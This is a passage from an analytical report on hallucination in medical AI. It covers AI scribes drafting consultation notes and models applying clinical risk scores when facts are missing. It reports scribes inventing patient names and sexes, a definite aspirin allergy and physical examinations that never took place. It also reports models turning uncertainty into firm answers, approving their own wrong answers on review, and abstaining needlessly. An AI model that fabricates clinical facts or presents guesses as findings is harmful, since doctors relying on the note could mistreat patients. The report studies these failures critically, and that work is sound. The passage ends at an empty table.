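A full transcript contains everything the doctor and patient said, but a note can also include things neither of them said. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, point out that most of a SOAP note is spoken during the consultation, except for the doctor's observations of how the patient looks and feels. A doctor's note in *PriMock57*, a collection of mock consultations by Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues (2022), includes "Looks well, not in pain", which a doctor can observe without saying so. Examination findings, a suspected diagnosis and the medication list in the patient's record may also go unsaid.

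A full transcript can therefore still have gaps, and some of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found look like gap filling:

- an urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned (major)
- a plan to rest and continue with Advil, a painkiller (minor)
- "No stiffness or loss of motion in joints", when only the neck had come up (minor)
- chest pain "possibly stress related", although the doctor had not suggested that cause (major)

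A note would normally contain each of these. Other hallucinations occurred even though the transcript had the right facts. One note reported no other significant symptoms, although the patient had mentioned tiredness and feeling hot. Another said that a cough had started two weeks earlier, when it had lasted more than three weeks.

In TORTUS's breakdown of 191 hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 10% were unsupported claims about causes. The rest contradicted the consultation (30%) or mixed up separate topics (17%), so the model was distorting information it had. At most about 101 hallucinations, or 0.8% of all note sentences, were therefore gap filling. The true number is probably lower, since a model can also invent something the note didn't need.

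The 0.8% is a share of all sentences, most of which had no gap to fill. The relevant figure is how often the model filled a gap when there was one (h1 in the earlier formula), but the study doesn't report the number of gaps needed to calculate it. If the 450 notes had one gap each on average, the 101 filled gaps would give a rate of 22%. With five gaps per note, the rate would be 4%.

Some later evidence from real consultations comes from TORTUS's chapter in the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), published by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator. TORTUS's product lets clinicians type in relevant information that nobody said aloud, and they did so in 15% of the consultations. Notes from those consultations had significantly less unsupported content of the kind that could affect a clinical decision. We would expect this if gaps in the input cause hallucinations.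 But TORTUS's own explanation is that the typed text also counts as a source, so it may have supported statements that would otherwise have been unsupported. The clinicians also chose when to add information, so those consultations may have differed in other ways.

### Which prompt changes helped

Asgari and colleagues changed the prompt or workflow from one experiment to the next and compared the errors. The main comparisons were:

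| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Extract individual facts from the transcript first, then write the note from them | Many more hallucinations and omissions |
| Revise the style instructions, ask for relevant negatives and allow "unknown" | Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, major omissions from 24 to 10 and minor omissions from 114 to 74 |
| Have the model review and revise its first draft | Slightly fewer minor hallucinations and major omissions |
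| Write to a customised template | More major hallucinations and minor omissions |

The option to write "unknown" is the most interesting of these for gap filling. It applied when the transcript did not describe the status of a problem. The researchers introduced it together with other style changes and an instruction to record negatives, such as the absence of a symptom. Asking for negatives should reduce omissions, and the clinicians classed it as a major omission when a note left out a patient's statement that they had no allergies. But the same instruction could work against the "unknown" option, because it may encourage the model to write "no allergies" when the subject never came up. Testing the prompt with and without "unknown" on transcripts that lack a required fact would separate the two effects.

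The evidence that iteration reduces hallucinations is also weak. TORTUS advertises a 75% reduction in major hallucinations on its product page, *The Shell*, based on a fall from four to one between two prompts. If the prompts were equally good, five hallucinations would split at least that unevenly by chance more than a third of the time.

Choosing the best of many prompts adds to the problem. The 450 notes covered 18 configurations, an average of 25 notes each, and at the overall rate 25 notes would contain 4.7 major hallucinations. About one in 19 configurations of that size would have no more than one by chance, so we'd expect roughly this result from the best of 18 even if all the prompts were equally good.

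The evidence on omissions is much stronger. In another series of experiments, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54, far too large a change to be due to chance. Total hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3.

### Does the tested system match the one in use?

There is a good argument for trusting a scribe's measured hallucination rate. Users of a general chatbot can ask anything and give as much or as little information as they like, but a scribe always gets a transcript, along with instructions that the company wrote and tested. If the company deploys the prompt it tested, the measured rate should hold in practice.

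Asgari and colleagues used their experiments to choose the prompt for TORTUS's product. The 1.47% hallucination rate covers all the configurations they tested, including ones they rejected, so the product's rate could well have been lower. TORTUS's *How we operate as a Class IIa device* says the company monitors hallucination and omission rates continuously after deployment, which should reveal any deterioration. Newer models probably make fewer errors too.

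This argument is stronger for scribes than for the insurance letters, which started from unusually tidy case descriptions. But it assumes that the transcripts and templates used in practice resemble those in the test, and TORTUS's chapter in the MHRA report gives reasons to doubt that. TORTUS's test data come largely from public collections of simulated consultations, which lack the interruptions, background noise and overlapping voices of real ones. Its customers also use hundreds of note templates, many of them customised, and using a customised template was one of the changes that increased major hallucinations in the original experiments.

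The public collections of consultation transcripts are unusually clean. Fareez, Parikh and colleagues (2022), in *A dataset of simulated patient-physician medical interviews*, corrected their transcripts by hand, partly because the speech recognition software often wrote "cost" for "cough". Their interviews cover only the patient's history, not the physical examination. Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues also had people transcribe their recordings. When they tried six speech recognition systems on the same audio, the best had a word error rate of 31%. Current systems are much better, but an AI scribe in a noisy clinic still works from an uncorrected transcript.

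TORTUS measured the same product on simulated and real consultations, with its safeguards switched on. Software split each note into short chunks and checked whether the transcript or the clinician's typed information supported them. On average, 0.2% of the chunks were unsupported in the simulated consultations and 1.1% in the real ones. The rate was higher in the real consultations even though TORTUS had added text to the simulated ones to make the system misbehave, which should have made them harder in one respect.

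With the safeguards off, a language model acting as judge found unsupported content that could affect a clinical decision in 2.9% of the chunks from real consultations. These chunks came from 39% of the notes. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the 84 major hallucinations can have affected at most 19% of the notes. The definitions are similar, but clinicians were the judges in that study, and the language model may have been stricter. For example, it flagged routine advice to seek help if symptoms worsened, because the doctor hadn't given that advice in the consultation. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the rate doubled in practice, but it doesn't support the idea that the rate stayed the same as in testing either.

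### Notes written by clinicians

Human notes contain errors too, and TORTUS claims that careful design can bring a model's error rate below the rates documented for clinicians. Asgari and colleagues tested this by asking several clinicians to write notes from transcripts and checking them for hallucinations and omissions. The clinicians' notes had slightly more major hallucinations but fewer omissions than the notes from the prompt that allowed "unknown". The comparison is fair in that the clinicians and the model worked from the same kind of input, although doctors don't normally write notes from a transcript. The prompt had also produced only one major hallucination, so a difference of a few sentences could reverse the result.

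In a larger comparison by Moramarco and colleagues, five general practitioners listened to 57 mock consultations and checked the notes that the consulting doctors had written. They found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in notes of about 17 sentences. The incorrect statements amount to an error in 7.7% of sentences, about five times GPT-4's 1.47%, while the doctors' omissions per note were close to GPT-4's 3.8.

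The five doctors who evaluated the human notes agreed too little for their error counts to be reliable by the usual standard. When a senior clinician rechecked two of the notes, he confirmed two errors in one and found none in the other. The evaluators had marked conditions that the consulting doctor had inferred but the patient had not stated. The same evaluators found errors in 18% of the sentences written by the models of the time, so a direct comparison favored the humans. The evaluators may have counted more errors than Asgari and colleagues' clinicians would have.

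Other studies confirm that human notes leave out a lot. *Lost in transcription* compared surgical ward-round notes with recordings of the rounds. Of the 1,775 points the researchers considered relevant, the notes recorded 4.2% incorrectly and omitted 32.0%. The 4.2% is a share of the points discussed, so it isn't directly comparable with an error rate per sentence of a note.

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* examined 49 recorded visits to US veterans' clinics. Nearly half of the clinicians' notes referred to information or observations that the reviewers could not verify. That is more than the 25–35% of GPT-4's notes that probably contained a hallucination, but the figures measure different things. Unlike a scribe that has only the transcript, a doctor can examine the patient, read the record and remember earlier visits, so a doctor's statement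 may well be true even if nothing in the recording supports it.

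## Three AI scribes working without a patient record

A scribe that receives only the conversation can't look up the patient's name, sex or allergies. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes without a patient record, and with no consultation date except what each product's own software supplied. Of the 565 notes the scribes wrote, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one failure that remained after a deliberately hostile review.

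That figure includes omissions and text filed under the wrong heading, so it isn't a hallucination rate. But in many of the failures the scribe filled in missing information, and the failures come from products on sale in 2026, whereas the notes behind the 1.47% per-sentence rate came from an early 2024 model.

The researchers build evaluation software commercially, so they have an interest in showing that scribes need checking. But they don't sell a scribe, and they have released their prompts, their software and all their findings.

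### How the study found and checked errors

Fox and colleagues call the products Scribes A, B and C and won't identify them. Scribes B and C processed audio, while Scribe A received the transcript and wrote two notes per consultation, one for each of two templates.

Claude Opus 5 then checked every note against its transcript in twelve passes. Eleven passes each covered one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or an examination that never took place, and the twelfth covered anything else. The model flagged 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue.

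Claude Opus 5, which had proposed these candidates, and GPT-5.5 reviewed each one with the whole note and transcript. They were told to refute a candidate if they could defensibly do so, and also when in doubt. A candidate counted as a verified failure if both models upheld it, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. Both upheld 423 candidates and the tiebreaks added 195, for a total of 618. Claude doesn't seem to have been lenient with its own candidates, since it refuted 90.6% of them and GPT-5.5 refuted 81.3%.

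The 618 findings include duplicates, because several passes could find the same mistake. A model grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, which left about 265 distinct errors. The 31.3% is a share of notes, so the duplicates don't affect it.

Two doctors checked samples without knowing which candidates the panel had upheld. One, an author of the study, accepted 20 of 21 verified failures. The other had no part in the study and accepted all 12 in a separate sample. The samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated as important but refuted, and the doctors judged all 13 genuine.

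The panel may therefore have been too strict, and the 31.3% figure may be too low. But doctors may also tend to agree with any claimed error they are shown. These two rejected only one item in 46, and the samples contained no deliberately false claims of error to test whether they could spot one. Adding some would be an easy improvement.

### Gaps that the scribes filled

The table shows the five largest groups of failures. The last column applies the definitions used here, which differ from the researchers' own scheme.

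| Failure | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medication missing or wrong | 111 | 47 | 33 | Mixed |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | Gap filling |
| Spoken diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 | Omission |
| Calendar date made from a phrase such as "yesterday" | 44 | 20 | 17 | Gap filling |
| Examination written up for a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 | Gap filling |

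The invented identities are the clearest cases. When a name was inaudible or nobody had mentioned the patient's sex, the scribes often made one up and used it throughout the note. Scribe C named one patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug that nobody had mentioned. It also called a man who gave his name as John Smith "a 32-year-old woman". For the UK recordings, these facts existed on cards that the scribes never received. Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues had given each actor a card with details of the patient to play, and their sample card begins with an age and sex.

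The date errors are less serious. One patient said that a pain had "started yesterday", and Scribe C dated it to August 9, 2026, more than four years after the recording. The scribes had calculated "yesterday" from the day the researchers ran the test. In a clinic, the same method would usually give the right date. One scribe's change of "last December" to December 2025 is harder to excuse, because that year conflicted with the age the patient had given. Invented years like this account for another 21 findings, but all come from two consultations.

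In the most dangerous example, a doctor asked about allergies during a consultation about chest pain, and the patient's answer was inaudible. Scribe B recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. If the patient were having a heart attack, a doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin, which would help. The most common answer is "no known drug allergies", so the scribe wasn't simply guessing from the base rate. Perhaps it wrote "aspirin" because the drug comes up so often in consultations about chest pain.

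Scribes B and C also described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, and Scribe C still wrote an examination section describing the rash. The details in such a section often come from the patient's own account, but the scribe falsely presents them as a clinician's observations.

Other products do similar things. *Beyond Literal Summarization* includes a sample note about a man who had smoked "for about fifteen years". The note records a "15 pack-year history", which would mean a pack a day, but nobody in the transcript mentions how much he smoked. The note also gives his age as 54, which is not in the transcript, although the researchers may have removed it when they anonymised the text.

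### Omissions and distortions

Many of the other failures, such as omissions, have nothing to do with gaps in the input. In some consultations where the doctor was prescribing a drug, the note left out the patient's answer about allergies. Scribe A often left out the diagnosis. In one case, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained the resulting advice without the diagnosis.

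In other cases the scribe had the fact and changed it:

- A doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and Scribe B recorded half that dose.
- Scribe C replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.
- An ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) that the practice still had to arrange went into a note as already done.
- A doctor suggested a thumb splint, immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, and Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied".

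These distortions count as hallucinations, but a more complete input wouldn't necessarily have prevented them. In the splint example, the transcript contained the correction.

Invented identities, dates, years and examinations make up 200 of the 618 findings, or about a third. The true share of gap filling is probably a little higher, because other groups also contain examples. The aspirin allergy is in the mixed group, and a smaller group includes notes that recorded disturbed sleep when nobody had mentioned sleep.

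The share also depends on how well the method detects each kind of failure. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave model judges pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. The judges picked out the flawed note 79–94% of the time, depending on the design, when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Chance is 50%. A count that relies on models to find errors will therefore tend to miss omissions and overstate the share of errors that are inventions.

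### Would a patient record have prevented these failures?

An obvious objection to the study is that the researchers themselves created the gaps that led to the errors they counted. In many clinics the scribe works inside the electronic health record, which already holds the consultation date and the patient's name, sex and date of birth. Such a scribe could take the name from the record instead of inventing a patient called Gemzar.

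Fox and colleagues recalculated the rate without the findings about invented identities and calendar dates, but kept every note in the total. Removing the identity findings left 27.3% of notes with a verified failure, and removing the date findings as well left 24.8%, or 140 notes. Only 37 of the 177 notes that originally failed had no other verified failure.

This is a good reply to the question of whether scribes make many errors, but it is weaker evidence about gap filling, because the remaining failures include all the omissions. About 87 notes (15.4%) contained at least one omission, so about 53 of the 140 failed notes, or at least 9% of all notes, must have failed for another reason. Those other reasons include distortions and misplaced text as well as invented facts.

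The researchers warn against reading 24.8% as the rate for a scribe connected to a record. A record might prevent other errors too, for instance by supplying the allergy status that was inaudible in the chest pain consultation, but it couldn't supply the findings of an examination that didn't happen. A record can also be out of date or lack the fact that the recording missed, and this study can't show what a scribe does when the record and the recording conflict.

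In the earlier formula, a patient record mostly lowers g, the share of cases with a gap. It doesn't obviously change h1, the hallucination rate when there is a gap. In a well-integrated product, g should be close to zero for names and sexes, but it won't be for examination findings, inaudible answers and questions the doctor never asked.

### How often did a scribe leave a gap open?

The invented identities that Fox and colleagues verified show that these scribes sometimes fill gaps with made-up details. We don't know how often, because they didn't count the gaps or how many a scribe left blank or marked as unknown, for example with "name not audible". We therefore can't calculate h1 for these products, just as we couldn't for GPT-4's notes.

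The published counts allow rough limits on how often the scribes invented an identity when a name or sex was missing. At least one scribe did so in 34 of the 142 consultations. The rate would be 24% even if all 142 had lacked a name or a sex, and 48% if only half had.

For invented examinations, it is possible to set an upper limit on the rate. Fox and colleagues had no reliable labels showing which consultations were remote, so they give only a count of ten. But Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues made all 57 of their recordings over telemedicine software, so none can have included a hands-on examination. At least 57 consultations were therefore remote, which puts the rate at no more than 18%. This limit covers only cases upheld by the hostile review, which upheld just 18 of the 225 candidates from the search for invented examinations.

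### Recorded consultations and written scenarios

The consultations came from four sources, and the share of notes with a verified failure differed widely between them.

| Source | Consultations | Audio | Notes | Notes with a verified failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK primary care, doctors with actors as patients | 57 | Original recordings | 228 | 43.4% |
| US outpatient visits, simulated | 45 | Synthetic speech | 180 | 28.3% |
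| Researchers' scenarios with planted traps | 30 | Synthetic speech | 120 | 18.3% |
| Researchers' scenarios by a writer unaware of the traps | 10 | Synthetic speech | 37 | 13.5% |

Notes of the UK recordings failed more than twice as often as notes of the scenarios with planted traps, even though the researchers had filled those scenarios with details that scribes tend to get wrong. The difference between the recordings and the researchers' own scenarios is too large to put down to chance, even if all the notes of one consultation count as a single observation. The difference between the two sets of scenarios could easily be due to chance.

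This fits the idea that tidy test material makes models look better than they are. Scenario writers usually make sure that the patient gives a sensible answer to each question. In the recordings, people with a range of accents talked over a phone line with office noise in the background, and some answers were lost. TORTUS found a difference in the same direction between simulated and real consultations. Even the UK recordings are fairly tidy compared with real consultations, because the patients were actors working from a card.

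But tidiness in this sense is only one explanation, and there are at least three others.

**Audio quality.** Only the UK consultations used original recordings, and these are several years older than the products. Mishearing a drug name has little to do with how complete the conversation was. Sound quality may also have mattered in another study, which compared notes by eleven AI scribes and by human note-takers on five simulated cases. The humans scored higher on all five. According to HealthDay, the largest difference was in a case of back pain, where the humans scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) adds that this consultation took place amid background noise. But this was only one case, and something else about it may have caused the difference.

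Audio can't explain all of the differences in failure rates between sources. The US consultations also used synthetic speech, and their notes still failed more often than those from the written scenarios, although that difference is small enough to be partly chance. Scribe A is a cleaner test because it received text, so misheard audio could not explain any variation in its failure rate by source.

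In a phone or video consultation, an AI scribe can record an examination that never happened. A set of consultations with more remote calls will contain more of these errors, however orderly the conversations are.

The four sources cover different illnesses, countries and styles of conversation. The companion paper warns against comparing scribes' scores across them because of how the team filtered its set of planted errors. That reason doesn't apply directly to the notes counted here.

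A better test would vary one thing at a time in the same consultation. Researchers could run it with clean and noisy audio, and with and without the patient's answer about allergies. Deleting only that answer would test directly whether the scribes make up missing information.

### How the review instruction changes the rate

The most important result for comparing studies comes from an experiment on how errors are counted. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 candidate errors from about a fifth of the notes again, under a more lenient instruction. The model had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want each error corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable, rather than try to refute it. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same.

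| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, told to refute | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Depending on the instruction, either just over a quarter of these notes or nearly all of them were counted as containing a failure. The choice of model also affected the count. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found failures in twice as many notes as Claude did. The lenient review upheld every candidate the panel had upheld and added 889 more.

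Neither rate can be taken as the true one, because nobody had an independent list of the real errors. The doctors who accepted all 13 refuted candidates seem to have applied something closer to the lenient standard. *Beyond Literal Summarization* had already reported a fourfold difference between two standards on one vendor's notes, but in that study the lenient judge also had access to a medical database, whereas here only the instruction changed.

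A strict standard reduces some types of error more than others. The panel upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabricated content but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. Reviewers can check whether a fact appears in the transcript, but they have to use judgement to decide whether a missing fact belonged in the note. This is one reason omissions make up only 23.1% of the verified failures, compared with 54–86% of errors in the earlier studies with human reviewers that Fox and colleagues cite.

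Subtracting one study's rate from another's therefore doesn't isolate the effect of missing information. Most of the difference between a low rate from a test with complete transcripts and Fox and colleagues' 31.3% could come from the unit, the types of error counted and the reviewer's instructions. Similar rates may not be comparable either. Fox and colleagues mention a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes, but that study used a single yes-or-no rating and didn't count omissions.

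Comparisons within one study are safer, because the same standard applies to both sides, but the size of the difference can still depend on that standard. Under the strict instruction, the worst scribe's share of upheld candidates was 4.5 times the best scribe's. Under the lenient one, the ratio was only 1.2, and a different scribe was worst. The difference between the recorded and written consultations might shrink in the same way. Researchers who estimate h1 − h0 should repeat the calculation with a second standard.

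### Replies and related evidence

As of early December 2026, no vendor appears to have replied to the study, and nobody appears to have published a replication. Vendors have little reason to respond while the products remain anonymous. The product terms prevent Fox and colleagues from releasing the notes, so outsiders can't recheck the figures for each scribe. But they can still apply the method to any product they have access to, and the model calls for the original 565 notes cost only about $530. Fox and colleagues ran their review panel only once, so repeating the review on the same notes would also be useful.

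The main published commentary, SmarterArticles' essay *The Third Listener* (2026), describes the headline figure as striking but carefully hedged. It focuses on the thumb splint and argues that a summary hides the decision behind it. Someone reading the finished note sees a definite statement and no sign that the doctor had changed their mind. A filled gap is just as hard to spot, since "Gemzar" looks like any other name the scribe might have heard.

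Evidence from everyday use is thinner but points to similar errors. Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports that Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, found scribes had mistranscribed drugs and diagnoses. These errors are distortions, and individual reports don't show how often they occur. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) reports that a University of Edinburgh review of 27 papers found that evidence about the risks of scribes lags behind their adoption in the United States.

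Fox and colleagues also had no clinicians' notes to compare with the scribes'. The vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes also found them in 20% of physicians' notes. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues had models audit doctors' notes for 53 of the UK recordings. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, and the average was 10.7. That audit used another standard, and most discrepancies across all grades were missing facts, so it doesn't show that the doctors did worse than the scribes. Comparing the two would require putting both sets of notes through the same review.

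## Clinical risk scores with items missing

A clinical risk score is a published rule that gives points for a fixed set of findings, and doctors base a decision on whether the total reaches a threshold. Anyone who knows the rule can see which findings are missing from a case description and whether they could change the decision. Researchers who study AI scribes can count the invented facts in a note, but they can hardly count the omissions, because nobody has a full list of what each note should contain.

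*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi et al., 2026) used 16 of these scores to give models the same task with and without the facts it requires. The results allow estimates of h0, the hallucination rate when no required facts are missing, and h1, the rate when some are.

### Which missing items matter

CHADS2, one of the 16 scores, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common type of irregular heartbeat. Patients get one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk, which is a reason to prescribe a blood thinner.

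When some items are unknown, the total could fall anywhere in a range. Let S_min be the total if every unknown item scores as low as possible, and S_max the total if every unknown item scores as high as possible. With a threshold T, the case is

- decidable if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T
- undecidable if S_min < T ≤ S_max

For CHADS2, T is 2.

| Known | Unknown | Possible total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
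| High blood pressure; under 75, no heart failure, no stroke | Diabetes | 1–2 | Undecidable |
| Previous stroke | Everything else | 2–6 | High risk |
| Under 75, no heart failure, no diabetes, no stroke | High blood pressure | 0–1 | Not high risk |

The number of missing items is a poor guide to whether a case is decidable. A previous stroke is enough to make the decision even if the other four items are unknown, but a single unknown item can leave another patient's risk undetermined. This report therefore counts a missing item as a gap only if the case is undecidable, and treats a decidable case as a complete input for this decision even though the exact score is unknown.

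A physician wrote 94 short cases for the benchmark. For each case, the model had to say whether the patient met a criterion, such as high risk, by answering "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". Of the cases, 32 were complete, 30 had items missing but were still decidable, and 32 were undecidable. The incomplete cases lacked facts about the patient, as real records do, whereas some other tests remove the correct option from an exam question.

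The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They first asked each model to explain the items and points of every score, then tested it only on the scores it had explained correctly, which were 88% of the scores on average. Most of the errors are therefore unlikely to come from not knowing the rules.

### Results with complete and incomplete cases

With a basic prompt, the models got 93–100% of the complete cases right but only 11–64% of the undecidable ones. GPT-5.2 recognised the fewest undecidable cases, 3 of 28.

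Watanabe and colleagues tried two other prompts. In one, they told the model to think step by step. In the other, they pleaded with it to answer only when very sure and otherwise to choose "Unable to determine", because the user would face prison for any mistakes. With the plea, accuracy on undecidable cases rose to 43–86%.

The table below adds up the wrong answers of all eight models, calculated from the published accuracies and numbers of cases.

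| Prompt | Wrong on complete cases | Wrong on decidable cases with items missing | Wrong on undecidable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 of 226 (2%) | 24 of 214 (11%) | 126 of 226 (56%) |
| Step by step | 2 of 226 (1%) | 21 of 214 (10%) | 102 of 226 (45%) |
| Step by step with a plea for caution | 3 of 226 (1%) | 29 of 214 (14%) | 82 of 226 (36%) |

A firm answer to an undecidable case counts as a hallucination because the input doesn't support it. On this task, h0 was therefore at most about 2%, while h1 was between 36% and 56%. A test that used only complete cases would have missed nearly all of these hallucinations.

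The physician also read the reasoning behind the 125 wrong answers to the step-by-step prompt. In 102 of them (82%), the model had assumed a value for a missing item. In another 18, it had treated the missing information as a reason to abstain or to choose the more severe category as a precaution. The 102 assumed values are probably much the same answers as the 102 errors on undecidable cases, although the paper doesn't say so. (It gives the total number of responses as 333, but its own case counts add up to 666, and the error counts fit only the larger number.)

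One of these errors concerned a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The Glasgow-Imrie score has eight items, and a score of 3 or more indicates severe disease. Four items were known and scored 0, but four blood tests were missing, so the total could be from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro listed the missing tests and calculated that at least three of them would have to be abnormal for the score to reach 3. It then answered "Not met" because the known results were reassuring.

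The model identified the missing items and correctly calculated what it would take to change the answer. Its only error was in the last step, where it turned "probably not severe" into "not severe". None of the three permitted answers could express "probably", though a doctor might well have found "probably not severe" useful. A reader who sees only "Not met" can't tell that half of the score's items were unknown.

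### Premature answers and needless abstention

Models also abstained when they had enough information. In one case, a newborn already had 7 points on the Apgar score, a quick check of a baby's condition after birth in which 7 or more counts as normal. GPT-5.2 answered "Unable to determine" because the baby's muscle tone was missing, even though that item could only have added points.

Needless abstention can delay treatment or lead to unnecessary tests. Watanabe and colleagues found that models and prompts with higher accuracy on undecidable cases tended to have lower accuracy on decidable ones (r = −0.45). They concluded that the models were changing how often they abstained overall without getting better at identifying undecidable cases, and that reducing premature answers inevitably increases needless abstention.

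For example, adding the request for caution raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on undecidable cases from 73% to 86% but lowered it on decidable ones from 81% to 62%.

But "inevitably" is too strong, because thinking step by step reduced both kinds of error at once. Gemini 3 Pro got every decidable case right with all three prompts, while its accuracy on undecidable cases rose from 43% to 67%. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 24 combinations of model and prompt come from only eight models. A correlation of −0.45 among eight independent points could easily be due to chance.

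Across all models, adding the plea prevented 20 premature answers and caused eight more errors on decidable cases. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a premature answer could lead to a patient with severe pancreatitis being sent home and abstaining means one more blood test, but it would be a bad one in an emergency where the missing test takes hours and the decision is already clear.

Asking the models to check their own work did not solve the problem. In a separate session, each model was given the case again with its earlier answer and judged whether the answer was correct. With the basic prompt, o3-pro approved all 32 of its answers to undecidable cases, though only 11 of the answers were right. A model that assumes normal values for missing items when it answers will probably make the same assumption when it reviews the answer.

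### When a missing test is evidence

Assuming that a missing result is normal can be reasonable. Doctors order tests partly because they are worried, so a missing test can suggest that nobody was worried. Statisticians call this informative missingness. In intensive care, for example, measuring the gases in a patient's arterial blood is invasive, so doctors usually reserve it for people with serious breathing problems. Patients without that test are, on average, less ill.

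Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2026), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, tested whether language models can use the absence of a test result as evidence. They gave models the test results from the first 48 hours of 500 real emergency admissions to a coronary care unit and asked for the probability that each patient would die there. A simple statistical model predicted deaths better when its inputs included which tests were missing, so the absences carried information.

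The researchers tried four ways of handling the missing tests. They scored the predictions by log-loss, a penalty equal to −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.69. The table shows the average log-loss for four sizes of the open model Qwen3, given in billions of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers).

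| Treatment of missing tests | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.07 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| List them as "Not measured" | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Also ask why they are missing | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Also say that a missing test is a sign of stability | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Marking the tests as "Not measured" barely helped. When the prompt asked the models to work out what the missing tests meant, the two larger models got worse because they tended to raise their risk estimates. All four models improved when the prompt told them that doctors had left out tests because the patient was stable.

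That improvement could have a less interesting explanation. If a model overestimates everyone's risk, any instruction that describes patients as stable will improve its score, whichever tests are missing. Kobayashi and colleagues have some evidence against this, since the patients whose predictions improved tended to be the same ones for whom the statistical model benefited from knowing which tests were missing. A better check would be to tell the language model that the tests were missing for a reassuring reason in a group where this is false. The language models were small and are now old, so stronger ones may need less help.

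Kobayashi and colleagues also prove a condition for inferring anything from an absence. Suppose that the chance of a test being missing depends only on facts already in the record:

P(missing | recorded facts, unrecorded facts) = P(missing | recorded facts)

If the decision to test depends only on recorded facts, then by Bayes' rule a missing test doesn't change the probabilities of the unrecorded facts. If the outcome depends only on the recorded and unrecorded facts, its probability doesn't change either. For example, if a hospital tests everyone over 60 and nobody younger, a missing test adds no information beyond the patient's age. A missing test can be informative only if something outside the record influenced whether it was done, such as a doctor's impression that the patient looked well, and that influence is also related to the outcome.

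The inference also depends on knowing why the information is missing. A blank could mean that a doctor saw no need for the test, that the laboratory lost the sample or that the result is at another hospital. If a patient types only some of their blood results into a chatbot, they may simply have picked the ones they thought were important. A model that has learned to treat missing tests as reassuring would be wrong to do so in that case.

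Even a legitimate inference from a missing item changes only a probability. The absence of a blood gas test may justify a lower estimate of the risk of death, but it doesn't justify writing "blood gases normal" in a letter, because nobody measured them.

In *ClinDet-Bench* the absences carried no such information, because the researchers had removed the items themselves. The models could not detect this, however, and some clinical writing does leave out normal findings. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, points out that MedCalc-Bench, a standard test of medical calculation, treats any item that a note doesn't mention as absent or normal. A model could therefore gain points on MedCalc-Bench and lose them on *ClinDet-Bench* for the same assumption. Some of the 102 errors may reflect this ambiguity about what a missing item means. *ClinDet-Bench* did offer "Unable to determine"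 as an answer, though, which was a strong hint that some cases would require it.

### Newer models and other tests

*ClinDet-Bench* is a small test. Each model answered at most 32 undecidable cases, once per prompt. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 57% with the step-by-step prompt has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 73%, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The difference between complete and undecidable cases is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers did not test doctors for comparison because they reasoned that a person who applied the rules correctly would score 100%, though doctors in a hurry might score lower.

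All eight models now have stronger successors. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published *ClinDet-Bench* results for the best current models, but related tests cover some newer models.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, showed models two incomplete cases side by side and asked which one contained enough information for a decision. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. They then added one relevant fact to the undecidable case without making it decidable. For example, they added that a patient was 68 when the missing stroke history could still change the CHADS2 result.

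| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Error rate | Error rate with a relevant fact added to the undecidable case |
|---|---|---|---|
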